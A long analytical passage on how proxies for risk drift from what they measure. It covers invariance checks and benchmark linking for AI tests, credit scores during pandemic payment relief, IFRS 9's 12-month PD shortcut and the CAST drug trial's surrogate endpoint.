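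Some questionnaires pass these checks and others fail. Van de Velde and colleagues gave three questionnaires on stress, exhaustion and mood to 237 Flemish teachers, three times at two-month intervals, and found adequate invariance at all four levels. They also list a study of Italian hospital staff, surveyed 16 months apart, in which a burnout scale's loadings stayed the same but its intercepts changed. *Assessing Callous-Unemotional Traits Across Early Adolescence* reports that a questionnaire given to more than 700 adolescents also failed at the intercept level. Researchers could not read a change in the average score as a change in the trait in either case.

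Researchers can fit the same kind of model to AI tests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did so for more than 4,000 language models and found that every latent structure they tried left some relationships between questions unexplained. To check invariance over time, an evaluator would have to fit the model separately to older and newer systems and compare the loadings and intercepts.

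These checks have a blind spot. If every intercept rises by the same multiple c of its question's loading, the expected score on each question becomes

τⱼ + cλⱼ + λⱼθ = τⱼ + λⱼ(θ + c),

which is exactly what a true rise of c in everyone's θ would produce. The checks can find questions that have changed relative to one another, but no analysis of the answers alone can find a shift of this kind. Detecting it takes outside knowledge about at least some of the questions.

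### Linking two editions of a test

The same ambiguity arises when a test has two editions. In the simplest item response models, the chance of passing a question depends only on ability minus difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point of each edition's scale is arbitrary. Test makers line up the two scales by including some identical questions in both editions.

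Suppose an old AI model has an ability of 1.2 logits on the old edition's scale, and a new model has an ability of 1.0 on the new edition's scale. The editions share four questions:

| Common question | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| D | 1.2 | −1.1 | 2.3 |

The average difference is 0.8. Adding this to the new model's ability gives 1.8 on the old scale, a gain of 0.6. But question D is an outlier, perhaps because someone published its answer and the newer models saw it in training. Without D, the average difference is 0.3, the new model's ability is 1.3 on the old scale, and the gain is only 0.1.

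A leaked answer to D is the more plausible explanation, but the numbers would be the same if A, B and C had all become 2 logits harder and D had not changed. If all four answers had leaked and made the questions easier by the same amount, the four differences would agree and nothing in the table would look wrong. This is most likely where someone gains from a high score and trains a model on the old questions.

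Van de Velde and colleagues cite simulation studies suggesting that averages can still be compared when some questions have changed, provided at least two per latent quantity stay the same. They also advise having a substantive reason for treating each question as changed, because researchers may otherwise be fitting noise.

An AI evaluator can also link the scales of two test editions by running an old model on the new edition, so that the editions share a test-taker instead of questions. This is possible because a model whose weights haven't changed has the same abilities as before. A school can't do the same with pupils, who learn more between tests. The method works only if the old model is still available, the testing set-up is the same, and the new edition isn't so hard that the old model fails nearly everything. The new questions must also be unfamiliar to the new model. Combined measures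 such as the Epoch Capabilities Index similarly depend on overlaps between models and tests.

### Differences between cases and changes within one

Even a perfectly linked scale may not show how risk changes within a single case. For the typists in the earlier example, the relation across people was the reverse of the relation within each person. The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose a bank uses card balances as a proxy for default risk, and has three borrowers:

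| Borrower | Balance, first year | Risk, first year | Balance, second year | Risk, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 6% | 2,000 | 7% |
| B | 4,000 | 3% | 5,000 | 4% |
| C | 8,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 2% |

In both years, borrowers with larger balances are safer, perhaps because lenders give larger limits to people with higher incomes. Yet each borrower becomes riskier as their own balance grows. The bank would expect, from comparing A and B in the first year, that risk falls by one percentage point for every extra 1,000 of balance. It would expect A's risk to fall to 5%, but it rises to 7%.

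The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that relations found by comparing people carry over to changes within a person only if, roughly, everyone follows the same process and that process doesn't change over time. The three borrowers fail the first condition because each starts from a different level of risk for reasons that the balance doesn't capture. A bank with repeated records can avoid the problem by relating changes in balance to changes in default rates among similar borrowers. An evaluator who has tested many AI models once each can only compare the models with one another.

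### Trends that share nothing but a direction

In repeated records, any two series that rise over the same period will correlate. Suppose two unrelated quantities each rise by 1 a year for 20 years, with random variation around the trend that has a standard deviation of 2. The trend gives each series a variance of about 33 and the random variation adds 4, so their correlation will be around 33/37, or 0.89. The correlation between their yearly changes will be zero on average.

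Series without a steady trend can mislead in the same way. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard regression test gave a significant result about three-quarters of the time, when it should have done so one time in twenty, a problem called spurious regression. AI test scores have risen for years, so a strong correlation with reports of AI-assisted crime over the same years would be weak evidence that the scores track the risk.

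Analyzing only yearly changes removes the shared trend, but it discards information about whether the two levels stay together in the long run. In 1987 Robert Engle and Clive Granger published a method that uses this information. A risk R and a score S that each drift without returning to a fixed level are **cointegrated** if some combination of them, R − bS, does keep returning to one. Suppose the score goes 10, 12, 15, 19, 24 while the risk goes 2.1, 2.3, 3.1, 3.7, 4.9. With b = 0.2, the combination is 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1. Both series have more than doubled, but R − 0.2S has stayed within 0.1 of zero. If the test had reached its ceiling at 15 while the risk kept rising, no value of b would have kept R − bS stable.

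Engle and Granger's test first estimates b by regression, then checks whether the gap tends to close again after it opens. The test uses a stricter standard than usual because fitting b already makes the gap small. Five values would be far too few, since the series must be long enough for the gap to open and close several times. Ten years of monthly data with a single recession provide only one example of how the relation behaves in a recession.

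The test also needs a record of R over time. A bank can use the default rate of a large portfolio, but an AI evaluator has no such record for hazardous capability. Using a second AI test in place of R would show only that two proxies move together, which they might do because developers train models for both. So for most AI risks, nobody can run the test that would distinguish a lasting link from a shared trend.

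Software that monitors the incoming data cannot fill the gap either. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to about 590,000 payment transactions and withheld the fraud outcomes for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. His monitoring detected the drift whenever the mix of transactions changed, but never when transactions looked the same as before and only their risk of fraud had changed. This is one author's preprint with simulated drift, but the second result would hold for any such method, because data that look the same contain no sign of the change.

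### Pandemic payment relief

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and lenders let people postpone payments, which changed what a clean credit record meant. The US government paused payments on federal student loans from March 2020 until the autumn of 2023. These loans make up about 90% of all student loans, according to the Boston Fed. FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume* explains that credit bureaus received no new reports of missed payments on them. Payment history makes up 35% of a FICO score. During the pause, a borrower who would have missed payments had the same record on those loans as one who would have made them all.

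Fortune (2022) reports New York Fed figures showing that the average score of low-income people with student loans rose from 575 in 2016 to 623 in the third quarter of 2021, while the average for those without student loans rose from 597 to 622. The extra gain of 23 points is consistent with an effect of the pause, although the comparison starts four years before the pandemic. Some of the general rise also reflected lower risk at the time. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* attributes the low default rates to government subsidies and reduced spending during lockdowns as well as to postponed payments.

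A change to the records gives clearer evidence of drift. In late 2022, a federal programme called Fresh Start marked all defaulted student loans as current. The median score of borrowers who had been in default in 2019 rose from 564 to 608 between early 2022 and early 2023, according to the CSLA Institute, which trains student-loan advisers. Relabelling a loan doesn't make its borrower better able to repay, so most of the 44-point rise probably came from a change in the measure. By the end of 2024, borrowers who had been behind on their student loans in 2019 had gained 103 points. That gain is harder to interpret, because borrowers selected because they had a bad year tend to recover anyway.

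Missed payments on other debts then increased. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) report that delinquency rates on car loans and credit cards were near record lows early in the pandemic but had passed their pre-pandemic levels by the third quarter of 2023. In *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025) report that the rates had reached levels last seen around the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders who relied on the scores of 2021 would have expected missed payments to fall. But these totals don't show how much of the increase was drift, since prices and interest rates also rose. Separating the two would require the default rate at each score before and after the relief.

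Rates within score bands can also mislead when borrowers move between bands. Suppose a subprime band contains 60 borrowers with a 20% risk and 40 with a 10% risk, for an average of 16%, and the band above contains 400 borrowers with a 2% risk. If relief lifts the 40 safer subprime borrowers into the upper band, the subprime average rises to 20% and the upper band's to 2.7%. Both bands look worse, although nobody's risk has changed. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that such migration played an important part in recent changes in subprime delinquency rates. They add in their Federal Reserve note that their simulations aren't meant to provide a "true" rate, and that delinquency could still get worse.

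Payment relief hid differences in risk that scores based on missed payments would otherwise have reflected, but lenders who could see which borrowers had received relief could recover some of this information. The credit bureau Experian, which sells such data, found that accounts leaving relief were more likely to fall behind later than accounts that had never had it, and that borrowers who kept paying during relief remained safer.

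The drift reversed when lenders began reporting missed student-loan payments again. The recorded delinquency rate on student loans rose from below 1% to nearly 8%, according to Fox Business' *Student loan delinquencies surge, sending credit scores plunging for borrowers*. FICO told Kelley Blue Book, a car-pricing service, that about two million people with car loans had a student-loan delinquency added to their files in early 2025. One in five of them lost 100 points or more, yet many were still paying their car loans on time. FICO described this as the scores catching up with reality. That may be right for the risk of missing any payment, but a car lender who treated the whole drop as added risk on its own loans would probably have overreacted.

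In Europe, relief disturbed a different proxy, the GDP forecasts that banks use to predict defaults. Defaults usually rise when the economy shrinks, but in 2020 GDP fell sharply while support measures helped keep default rates among the lowest in ten years. The European Banking Authority (EBA) warned in *IFRS 9 Implementation by EU Institutions* (2023) that this combination "may also impair the historical correlations" between GDP and defaults.

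A small example shows how much one such year can distort the prediction. Suppose GDP growth in four years was 3%, 1%, −1% and −3%, and default rates were 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The fitted line adds half a percentage point of defaults for each point of lost growth, and predicts a default rate of 4.5% if GDP falls by 4%. Adding a fifth year, in which GDP fell by 6% but relief held defaults at 1%, shrinks the slope from 0.5 to about 0.06 and lowers the prediction for the same 4% fall to 2.4%. A bank that used this line would set aside too little for a recession without relief.

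Of the banks the EBA surveyed, nine used the defaults of 2020 and 2021 without adjustment, six adjusted them, and twelve left them out of their historical records. Six of those twelve also made a separate allowance for defaults that might arrive once relief ended. Leaving the years out preserves the older relation between GDP and defaults, which seems reasonable if the next recession comes without similar government support. But it also discards the only recent evidence of how borrowers fare with that support.

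## When can default risk over the next year stand in for default risk over a loan's life?

Under IFRS 9, a bank must decide at every reporting date whether each loan has become significantly riskier since the bank made it. If not, the loan stays in Stage 1, and the bank sets aside only what it expects to lose from defaults in the next twelve months. If so, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the bank sets aside what it expects to lose from defaults over the rest of the loan's life. Stage 3 is for loans that are already credit-impaired.

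A move to Stage 2 can increase the allowance many times over. In the IFRS Foundation's example of a ten-year loan of 1,000,000, the Stage 1 allowance was 1,250. If the same loan were in Stage 2 with a lifetime PD of 9.1%, the allowance would be about 22,800, ignoring discounting and repayments.

The bank compares each loan's current default risk with its risk when the loan began. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Significant increases in credit risk* (2015), a given rise in percentage points is more significant for a loan that began with a lower risk. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the standard, considered and rejected a simpler rule that would have put every loan above a fixed level of risk into Stage 2. It did so partly because a loan that was risky from the start, and whose interest rate reflected that risk, would always have needed a lifetime allowance,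 even if its risk had not increased.

The IASB also chose to track the probability of default (PD) rather than the expected loss, because banks already used PD to manage their loans and could track it at lower cost. The IFRS Foundation's *Assessing when to recognise lifetime expected credit losses* (2013) acknowledges that such a test can miss a loan when the bank would now lose more in a default but the borrower is no more likely to default than before. The lifetime PD is therefore already a proxy for the bank's economic loss, and a bank that tracks the 12-month PD instead is using a proxy for that proxy.

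### The permission to look one year ahead

Paragraph 5.5.9 of IFRS 9 tells banks to use the change in the risk of default over a loan's expected life. Paragraph B5.5.13 then offers a shortcut. If defaults on comparable loans haven't clustered at one point in the loan's life, a change in the 12-month risk "may be a reasonable approximation" of the change in the lifetime risk. The bank may then use the 12-month risk unless circumstances indicate that it needs a lifetime assessment. Paragraph B5.5.14 gives three examples of when the shortcut may not suit a loan with more than a year to run:

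- the borrower has no significant payments to make until after the next 12 months;
- the economy, or something else that affects credit, changes in a way that the 12-month risk doesn't adequately reflect;
- a change affects the borrower's risk only after the next 12 months, or affects it more strongly then.

The IASB's draft of March 2013 was stricter, allowing the 12-month PD only if the information a bank had considered did not suggest that a lifetime assessment would give a different outcome. Many commenters feared that banks would have to do both assessments and prove that the results matched, which would have defeated the purpose of the shortcut. Some wanted permission to use the 12-month PD in every case. Others worried instead that banks would be slow to recognise losses on loans with one large repayment at the end.

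The staff replied that the IASB had never intended banks to do both assessments, and that the 12-month PD was generally a reasonable approximation. They proposed the "unless circumstances indicate" wording that is now in the standard, along with examples of when the approximation would not be appropriate. In their version, one example referred to "an abnormal shift in the risk curve".

Many banks read the draft as requiring evidence that the 12-month PD was a good proxy for lifetime risk. The final text lets a bank use the 12-month PD until there is evidence that it isn't, which saves banks a lot of effort. However, the changes that matter most here raise lifetime risk without changing the 12-month PD, so a bank that calculates only that PD has to learn about them in some other way.

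In 2015 the IFRS Foundation received a question about whether a bank had to check every year that the 12-month PD was still suitable. The submitter described three possible reviews. In a quantitative review, the bank would calculate lifetime PDs each year and compare them with the 12-month PDs. In a qualitative review, it would ask whether circumstances had changed, and would switch to a lifetime assessment only if they had. In a recalibration, it would estimate how the main economic factors affected lifetime risk and adjust the 12-month PD to match. The submitter argued that the first two would make the shortcut much less useful, because a bank would still have to be able to produce lifetime PDs.

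The IFRS Foundation's staff answered that IFRS 9 does not prescribe a particular review. They said a bank should remember why it originally judged the 12-month PD suitable, and reconsider if circumstances cast doubt on that judgement. If it concludes that the 12-month PD is no longer suitable, even a recalibrated figure has to capture changes in risk over the whole expected life. This answer comes closest to the qualitative review. It also means that recalibration saves less work than it seems to, because a bank needs at least a rough estimate of the lifetime PD to choose the right adjustment.

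### When the two risks move together

News about a borrower might multiply the hazard rate by the same number m at every moment of the loan's remaining life. The chance of getting through a year without default then changes from s to sᵐ. If s₁ is the original chance for the first year, s₂ for the second and so on up to the last year n, then after the news

1 − 12-month PD = s₁ᵐ

1 − lifetime PD = (s₁s₂…sₙ)ᵐ.

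Let k = ln(s₁s₂…sₙ) / ln s₁, which is the power of s₁ that equals the whole product. Substituting s₁ᵏ for the product gives

1 − lifetime PD = (1 − 12-month PD)ᵏ.

k depends on how many years remain and how the hazard is spread over them, but not on m. So if news only changes m, a single rising curve connects the two PDs. They always move in the same direction, and a fixed threshold for one corresponds to a fixed threshold for the other. If the hazard is constant, k is the number of years left.

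The table applies this to a ten-year loan that starts with a PD of 0.5% in every year.

| Annual PD | 12-month PD | Lifetime PD | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in every year | 0.5% | 4.9% | 10 |
| 1% in every year | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10 |
| 0.5% in year 1, 1% in years 2 to 10 | 0.5% | 9.1% | 19.0 |
| 1.5% in year 1, 0.5% in years 2 to 10 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 4.0 |

When every year worsens equally, the 12-month PD doubles and the lifetime PD almost doubles. When only years 2 to 10 worsen, the lifetime PD rises nearly as much, but the 12-month PD doesn't change. A change in k changes the mapping between the two PDs, and in the second case this drift accounts for the entire increase in the lifetime PD.

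When only the first year worsens, the 12-month PD triples but the lifetime PD rises by just a fifth. In the earlier formula, movement along the new mapping adds 3.9 percentage points and drift subtracts 2.9. The examples in B5.5.14 mostly cover increases that a 12-month PD would miss, with little on increases it would exaggerate. Exaggeration leads a bank to set aside too much rather than too little, which may be why the rule-makers worried less about it.

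A recession is likely to raise risk most in the near term. If the annual PD rises from 0.5% to 1.5% in the first year and the excess then halves each year, the lifetime PD rises from 4.9% to 6.8%. The 12-month PD triples, while the lifetime PD rises by less than 40%. The 12-month PD still moves in the right direction, but a threshold for the percentage increase that suited lifetime PDs would be too low for it.

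The lifetime PD also has a scale problem, because it can't exceed 100%. If a borrower's annual PD triples from 5% to 15%, the ten-year PD only doubles, from 40% to 80%. A rule that required the lifetime PD to triple could never apply to this loan. Banks can avoid this by annualising the lifetime PD, which means finding the constant annual PD that would produce it. Here the annualised figures are 5% and 15%, which show the threefold increase.

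### Loans that get older

A lifetime PD falls as a loan approaches its end, because there is less time left to default. After five years, the ten-year loan with an annual PD of 0.5% has a remaining lifetime PD of 2.5%. If its annual PD has doubled to 1% by then, the remaining lifetime PD is 4.9%, the same as on the day the bank made the loan. A bank that compared only these two lifetime figures would miss the increase in risk.

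The right comparison is with the risk the bank originally expected for the same remaining years, which is 2.5%. The IASB proposed this comparison in its 2013 draft, and the IFRS Foundation quotes the board's view that the result should not change just because the loan is closer to maturity.

For a loan with a constant hazard, this is an advantage of the 12-month PD, which always covers one year. It was 0.5% at the start and is 1% now, so the doubling is obvious. But few loans have a constant hazard. For example, a company might pay only interest for ten years and then have to repay everything at once. Its annual PD might be 0.1% for nine years and 5% in the tenth, for a lifetime PD of 5.9%. At the start of the tenth year, its 12-month PD will be fifty times what it was when the bank made the loan, even though everything has gone as expected.

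Comparing like with like solves this too. If news has multiplied all the remaining hazards by m, then for any period

m = ln(1 − PD now) / ln(1 − PD originally expected for the same period).

The answer is the same whether the period is the next year or the rest of the loan's life (2.0 for the five-year-old loan above). So the 12-month PD can replace the lifetime PD exactly if the remaining hazards all change by the same factor and the bank compares today's 12-month PD with the one it originally expected for this particular year.

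On this reasoning, the shortcut can still be valid when defaults cluster at the end of a loan. If all of the company's hazards doubled, its 12-month PD would double along with its lifetime risk. But news about a final repayment rarely changes default risk in the earlier years as much. A company can have plenty of cash for interest payments while its chances of refinancing get worse. If its tenth-year PD rises from 5% to 10%, its lifetime PD rises from 5.9% to 10.8%, but its 12-month PD stays at 0.1% for another nine years. The rule about clustering is a rough way to exclude such loans without requiring banks to estimate every hazard.

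### How European banks justified the shortcut

In its 2023 survey, the EBA found that 14 of 37 large banks used the 12-month PD as a proxy for the lifetime PD. Their main reason was that the two gave similar or highly correlated results.

Similar results are good evidence if the bank has checked that changes in the 12-month and lifetime PDs agree. A high correlation between them is much weaker evidence, because it mostly reflects the differences between safe and risky borrowers. For example, three ten-year loans with constant annual PDs of 0.5%, 1% and 2% have lifetime PDs of 4.9%, 9.6% and 18.3%. If the annual PDs for years 2 to 10 double, the lifetime PDs rise to 9.1%, 17.5% and 32.1%. The 12-month PDs stay the same, and their correlation with the lifetime PDs is still above 0.99.

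The EBA objected to several other reasons banks gave for using 12-month PDs. Some banks said they had no lifetime PDs for loans that predated IFRS 9. The EBA pointed out that, under the standard, if a bank can't tell without undue cost or effort whether an old loan has become significantly riskier, it should provide for lifetime losses unless the loan's current risk is low. Other banks said they had no lifetime PDs for any loans in the portfolios the EBA was studying, or that the 12-month PD was the best estimate of a loan's initial quality. The EBA accepted that the 12-month PD could be a suitable starting point for estimating initial quality, but this doesn't show that later changes in the 12-month PD will match changes in the lifetime risk.

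The EBA expects banks to do "a robust analysis in advance" to show that the approximation is reasonable. This is close to the burden of proof that the IASB had removed from its draft. The IASB wanted a standard that companies could apply at reasonable cost, while the EBA wants banks to recognise losses in time. The algebra above favours the EBA's position for long loans, where most of the lifetime risk lies beyond the twelve months that the proxy covers.

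Climate change tests the shortcut because many of its effects on borrowers lie years ahead. For example, a house with a ten-year mortgage might become hard to insure after five years. If this raises the annual PD from 0.5% to 1.5% for years 6 to 10, the lifetime PD rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, about as much as if the PD had doubled in every year. But the 12-month PD doesn't rise until the end of year 5. The EBA found that very few banks had included climate and sustainability risks in their models of expected losses, although it considered those risks material.

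Banks can also miss news that affects a group of borrowers before it shows in anyone's PD. If a town's largest employer announces it will close in eighteen months, a lender may not know which of its customers work there. IFRS 9 allows for this through collective assessment, in which the bank moves a portion of the affected loans to Stage 2 without identifying which borrowers will struggle to repay. Most banks in the EBA's survey made no collective assessments. Some adjusted their total allowances by judgement instead, but this generally moved few loans to Stage 2.

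A later report by the EBA (2026) suggests that even the 12-month PD depends heavily on why a bank calculated it. Using data from December 2024, the EBA compared the 12-month PDs that banks used in their accounts with the regulatory PDs they used to calculate their capital requirements. For mortgages, the accounting PD was 63% of the regulatory PD at the median bank. It was below 22% at a tenth of the banks and above 129% at another tenth. The EBA gives several possible reasons, including that regulatory PDs have safety margins and minimum values, and that accounting PDs respond more to current economic conditions.

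That difference in sensitivity matters because the IASB had suggested that banks could use their regulatory systems as a starting point. Regulators expect the PDs from these systems to reflect default rates averaged over many years. If the default rate has been 1% for years and then doubles, a ten-year average rises only to 1.1% in the first year. A bank that compared regulatory PDs would see a 10% rise even though current risk had doubled. The EBA found that default rates on most retail loans had been rising since 2022, and that in some cases regulatory PDs had risen by less.

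### Where banks set the threshold

IFRS 9 does not say how large an increase in default risk must be to count as significant. The EBA expects banks to treat a threefold increase in the annualised lifetime PD as a backstop, meaning the latest point at which a loan should move to Stage 2. It generally expects banks to move loans earlier than that, especially those that were already risky. Tripling adds only 0.2 percentage points to a PD of 0.1% a year, but 20 points to a PD of 10%. Under the backstop alone, a loan that started at 10% could reach 29% and stay in Stage 1.

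Several banks had left more than 3% of their exposures in Stage 1 even though the PD had at least tripled. The EBA took this as a sign that their tests were moving loans too late. It also looks at how many loans go from Stage 1 to Stage 3, because a loan should normally pass through Stage 2 before it goes bad. Typically, 0% to 3% of a bank's Stage 1 loans made this move over a year. A high share doesn't prove that a bank's threshold is wrong, since some borrowers default after a sudden shock that no score could have predicted. But this is one of the few checks based on what happened to the loans rather than on another estimate of their risk.

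One reason loans can stay in Stage 1 is an exemption for low credit risk. It lets a bank assume that a loan has not become significantly riskier if its current risk is still low, by a standard such as an investment-grade rating. Almost a third of the banks used the exemption, and they set different limits on what counted as low. With a limit of 0.3%, for example, a loan whose PD rises from 0.05% to 0.25% stays in Stage 1 even though its risk has increased fivefold. The exemption is reasonable for a loan that remains very safe, but the EBA was surprised that banks used it so widely on retail and small-business loans, where defaults are relatively common.

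Other banks use a quantile approach, which sets the threshold at the PD increase that only a small share of the bank's own loans, such as 5%, exceeded in past data. In a calm period, perhaps 5% of loans have PDs that more than doubled, so the threshold is a twofold increase. If a recession then makes every loan's increase twice as large and the bank recalculates, the threshold becomes fourfold, and 5% of loans still exceed it. A loan whose PD has tripled would move to Stage 2 in the calm period but stay in Stage 1 in the recession.

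A bank can use such a threshold to identify the loans that have deteriorated most, but not to tell whether more loans than usual have deteriorated. The EBA warned that thresholds which loosen in bad times would not meet the requirements of IFRS 9. A bank could get most of the benefit of using its own data by calculating the threshold once, over a period that included both good and bad years, and then keeping it fixed.

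### Grades and ratings

Many banks sort borrowers into internal grades, and seven banks in the EBA's survey listed a change of grade among their main signals of increased risk. Counting how many grades a borrower has fallen works well if each step multiplies the risk by a similar amount, as when the PD doubles with every grade, from 0.1% in grade 1 to 1.6% in grade 5. If the steps are uneven, the same fall multiplies the PD by more for some borrowers than for others.

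A single cut-off grade is less reliable. The IFRS Foundation describes a bank that offered a loan product on the same terms to all customers in grades 1 to 5 and did not keep track of each loan's original grade. The bank wanted to know whether it could move loans to Stage 2 when they fell below a set grade. If the probability of default doubles at each step and the cut-off is grade 5, a borrower who started in grade 1 can become sixteen times as likely to default without crossing it, while a borrower who started in grade 5 crosses it after one doubling. The IASB allows banks to compare a loan's current risk with the highest risk they would have accepted at the start, but only if the loans in the portfolio started with similar risks.

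Grades also tend to lag. The EBA notes that banks base them largely on past and current information, particularly for individuals and small firms, so a grade may not reflect a forecast that the economy will worsen. The EBA expects banks that rely on grades to add such forecasts separately.

In 2017 the economists Jens Hilscher and Mungo Wilson found that a simple model based on public financial information predicted corporate failures better than credit ratings from agencies such as S&P did. But ratings did contain information about how strongly a company's default risk rises when default risk is rising across the economy. Investors care about this risk because they can't remove it by holding many different bonds. A rating can therefore be useful to an investor but a poor choice for a bank that wants to know whether one borrower's probability of default has changed.

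### Missed payments as a signal

A late payment is the simplest signal. Under IFRS 9, a bank must presume that a loan has become significantly riskier once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless it has evidence to the contrary. The presumption is meant as a last resort, because risk usually rises before a borrower misses a payment. If a bank can get more forward-looking information without undue cost or effort, it has to use it.

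In *Defining and comparing SICR-events for classifying impaired loans under IFRS 9*, Botha, Oberholzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether banks would do better to predict late payments directly than to compare PDs. They used records of home loans from a large South African bank between 2007 and 2019. They counted a loan as having deteriorated if the borrower was behind by at least a set number of payments (one or two) for a set number of months in a row (one, two or three). They then fitted statistical models to predict this 3 to 36 months ahead, using information about the borrower, the loan and the economy. They compared 27 combinations of payments behind, months in a row and how far ahead the models predicted.

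Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen loan that later deteriorates than to one that doesn't. Random guessing scores 50%. For the simplest definition of deterioration, one payment behind in a single month, accuracy was 91.3% at 3 months ahead, 84.8% at 12 months and 79.0% at 36 months.

The share of loans that deteriorated responded most to the financial crisis when the forecast horizon was between 6 and 12 months, although forecasts at these horizons were not the most accurate. With a 3-month horizon, the share stayed fairly steady over the years and failed to track the rise in defaults during 2007 and 2008. Horizons of more than 24 months had the same problem. Botha and colleagues chose 9 months as the best compromise.

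Requiring borrowers to be behind for several months in a row involved a similar trade-off. At the 9-month horizon, requiring three months instead of one raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.9%, because it filtered out people who were late once and then caught up. But it cut the share of loans that counted as deteriorating from 6.1% to 3.8% and made that share respond less to the crisis.

Waiting until borrowers were two payments behind to count their loans as deteriorating worked badly. Only about 0.6% of loans then counted, compared with about 6% when one missed payment was enough. During the financial crisis, that share was lower than the default rate, so a bank using this definition would have recognised many losses too late. Botha and colleagues took this as support for the 30-day presumption.

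They also compared their approach with the usual test of whether a loan's PD has risen enough since the loan began, using each method to classify every loan as deteriorating or not. Accuracy was the average of the share of deteriorating loans flagged and the share of other loans left unflagged. One of their best models, which predicted two consecutive months of arrears 9 months ahead, scored 76.8%. Flagging every loan whose PD had risen at all scored 66.4%, and flagging only those whose PD had more than doubled scored 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy kept falling as they raised the threshold, so a threefold increase would have done no better.

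The ranking of the two PD thresholds reversed when Botha and colleagues compared the total number of loans flagged. Flagging every loan whose PD had risen produced far too many flags, with an average error more than seven times that of flagging only loans whose PD had doubled. The stricter threshold gave roughly the right total over the whole period but flagged too few loans during the financial crisis. A bank could therefore hold an allowance of about the right size in normal years but assign much of it to the wrong loans.

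This comparison probably makes the PD test look worse than it is. The result depends on how good the PDs were, and Botha and colleagues used a basic PD model that they considered typical. They also scored the PD test on how well it predicted arrears one month ahead, but scored their own model on a different outcome nine months ahead. Most importantly, the two methods measure different things. If a borrower was high-risk from the start and then falls behind as expected, the comparison counts this as a failure of the PD test, even though the borrower's risk may never have increased. A fairer comparison would score both methods on whether they found the loans whose risk had risen above what the bank originally expected, but this would require a separate estimate of each loan's risk.

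## Can an action move the score without moving the risk?

People often act to change a score once they have seen it. A doctor who measures high blood pressure prescribes a drug to lower it, and a bank that sees a borrower falling behind may reschedule the payments. A score that predicts risk well when nobody interferes with it can then mislead, because the action may change the score without changing whatever made it a sign of risk.

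Medical researchers have studied this problem closely because so many drug trials depend on **surrogate endpoints**, which are measurements used in place of directly measuring how patients feel, function or survive. Between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, and sometimes there is no alternative. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fever, which doesn't circulate in Europe. Counting infections in a vaccine trial there would reveal little, so researchers measure antibodies instead.

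### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

According to Veeva's listing of the trial's design, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began assigning patients to treatments in June 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first took the drugs openly so that doctors could see whether the beats subsided. Only patients who responded entered the main comparison, so everyone in it had a score the drugs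 could improve. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

In April 1989, the CAST investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them had died. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

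| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs suppressed irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died of an irregular rhythm on the drugs as on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 20 patients treated.

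Milder problems (fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks) were about equally common in both groups, so a trial using any of them as its outcome would also have missed the harm.

The investigators kept comparing moricizine with placebo in a second phase called CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems, for example by enrolling only people 4 to 90 days after a heart attack. They stopped this phase early in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

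The investigators could not say how encainide and flecainide caused the extra deaths. The extra beats may be mainly a sign of damaged heart muscle, which the drugs did nothing to repair. That would explain why suppressing the beats didn't help, but the drugs must also have done harm in some other way for deaths to increase.

Without a placebo group, doctors might have drawn the opposite conclusion by comparing patients whose extra beats subsided on the drugs with patients whose extra beats continued. If less damaged hearts respond better to the drugs, the first group would have lived longer, and the drugs would have seemed to be the cause.

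### Two drugs approved on a surrogate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug early because of its effect on a surrogate. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. By their account, later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer has since withdrawn the drug. The treatment moved the score but, unlike in CAST, the outcome did not change.

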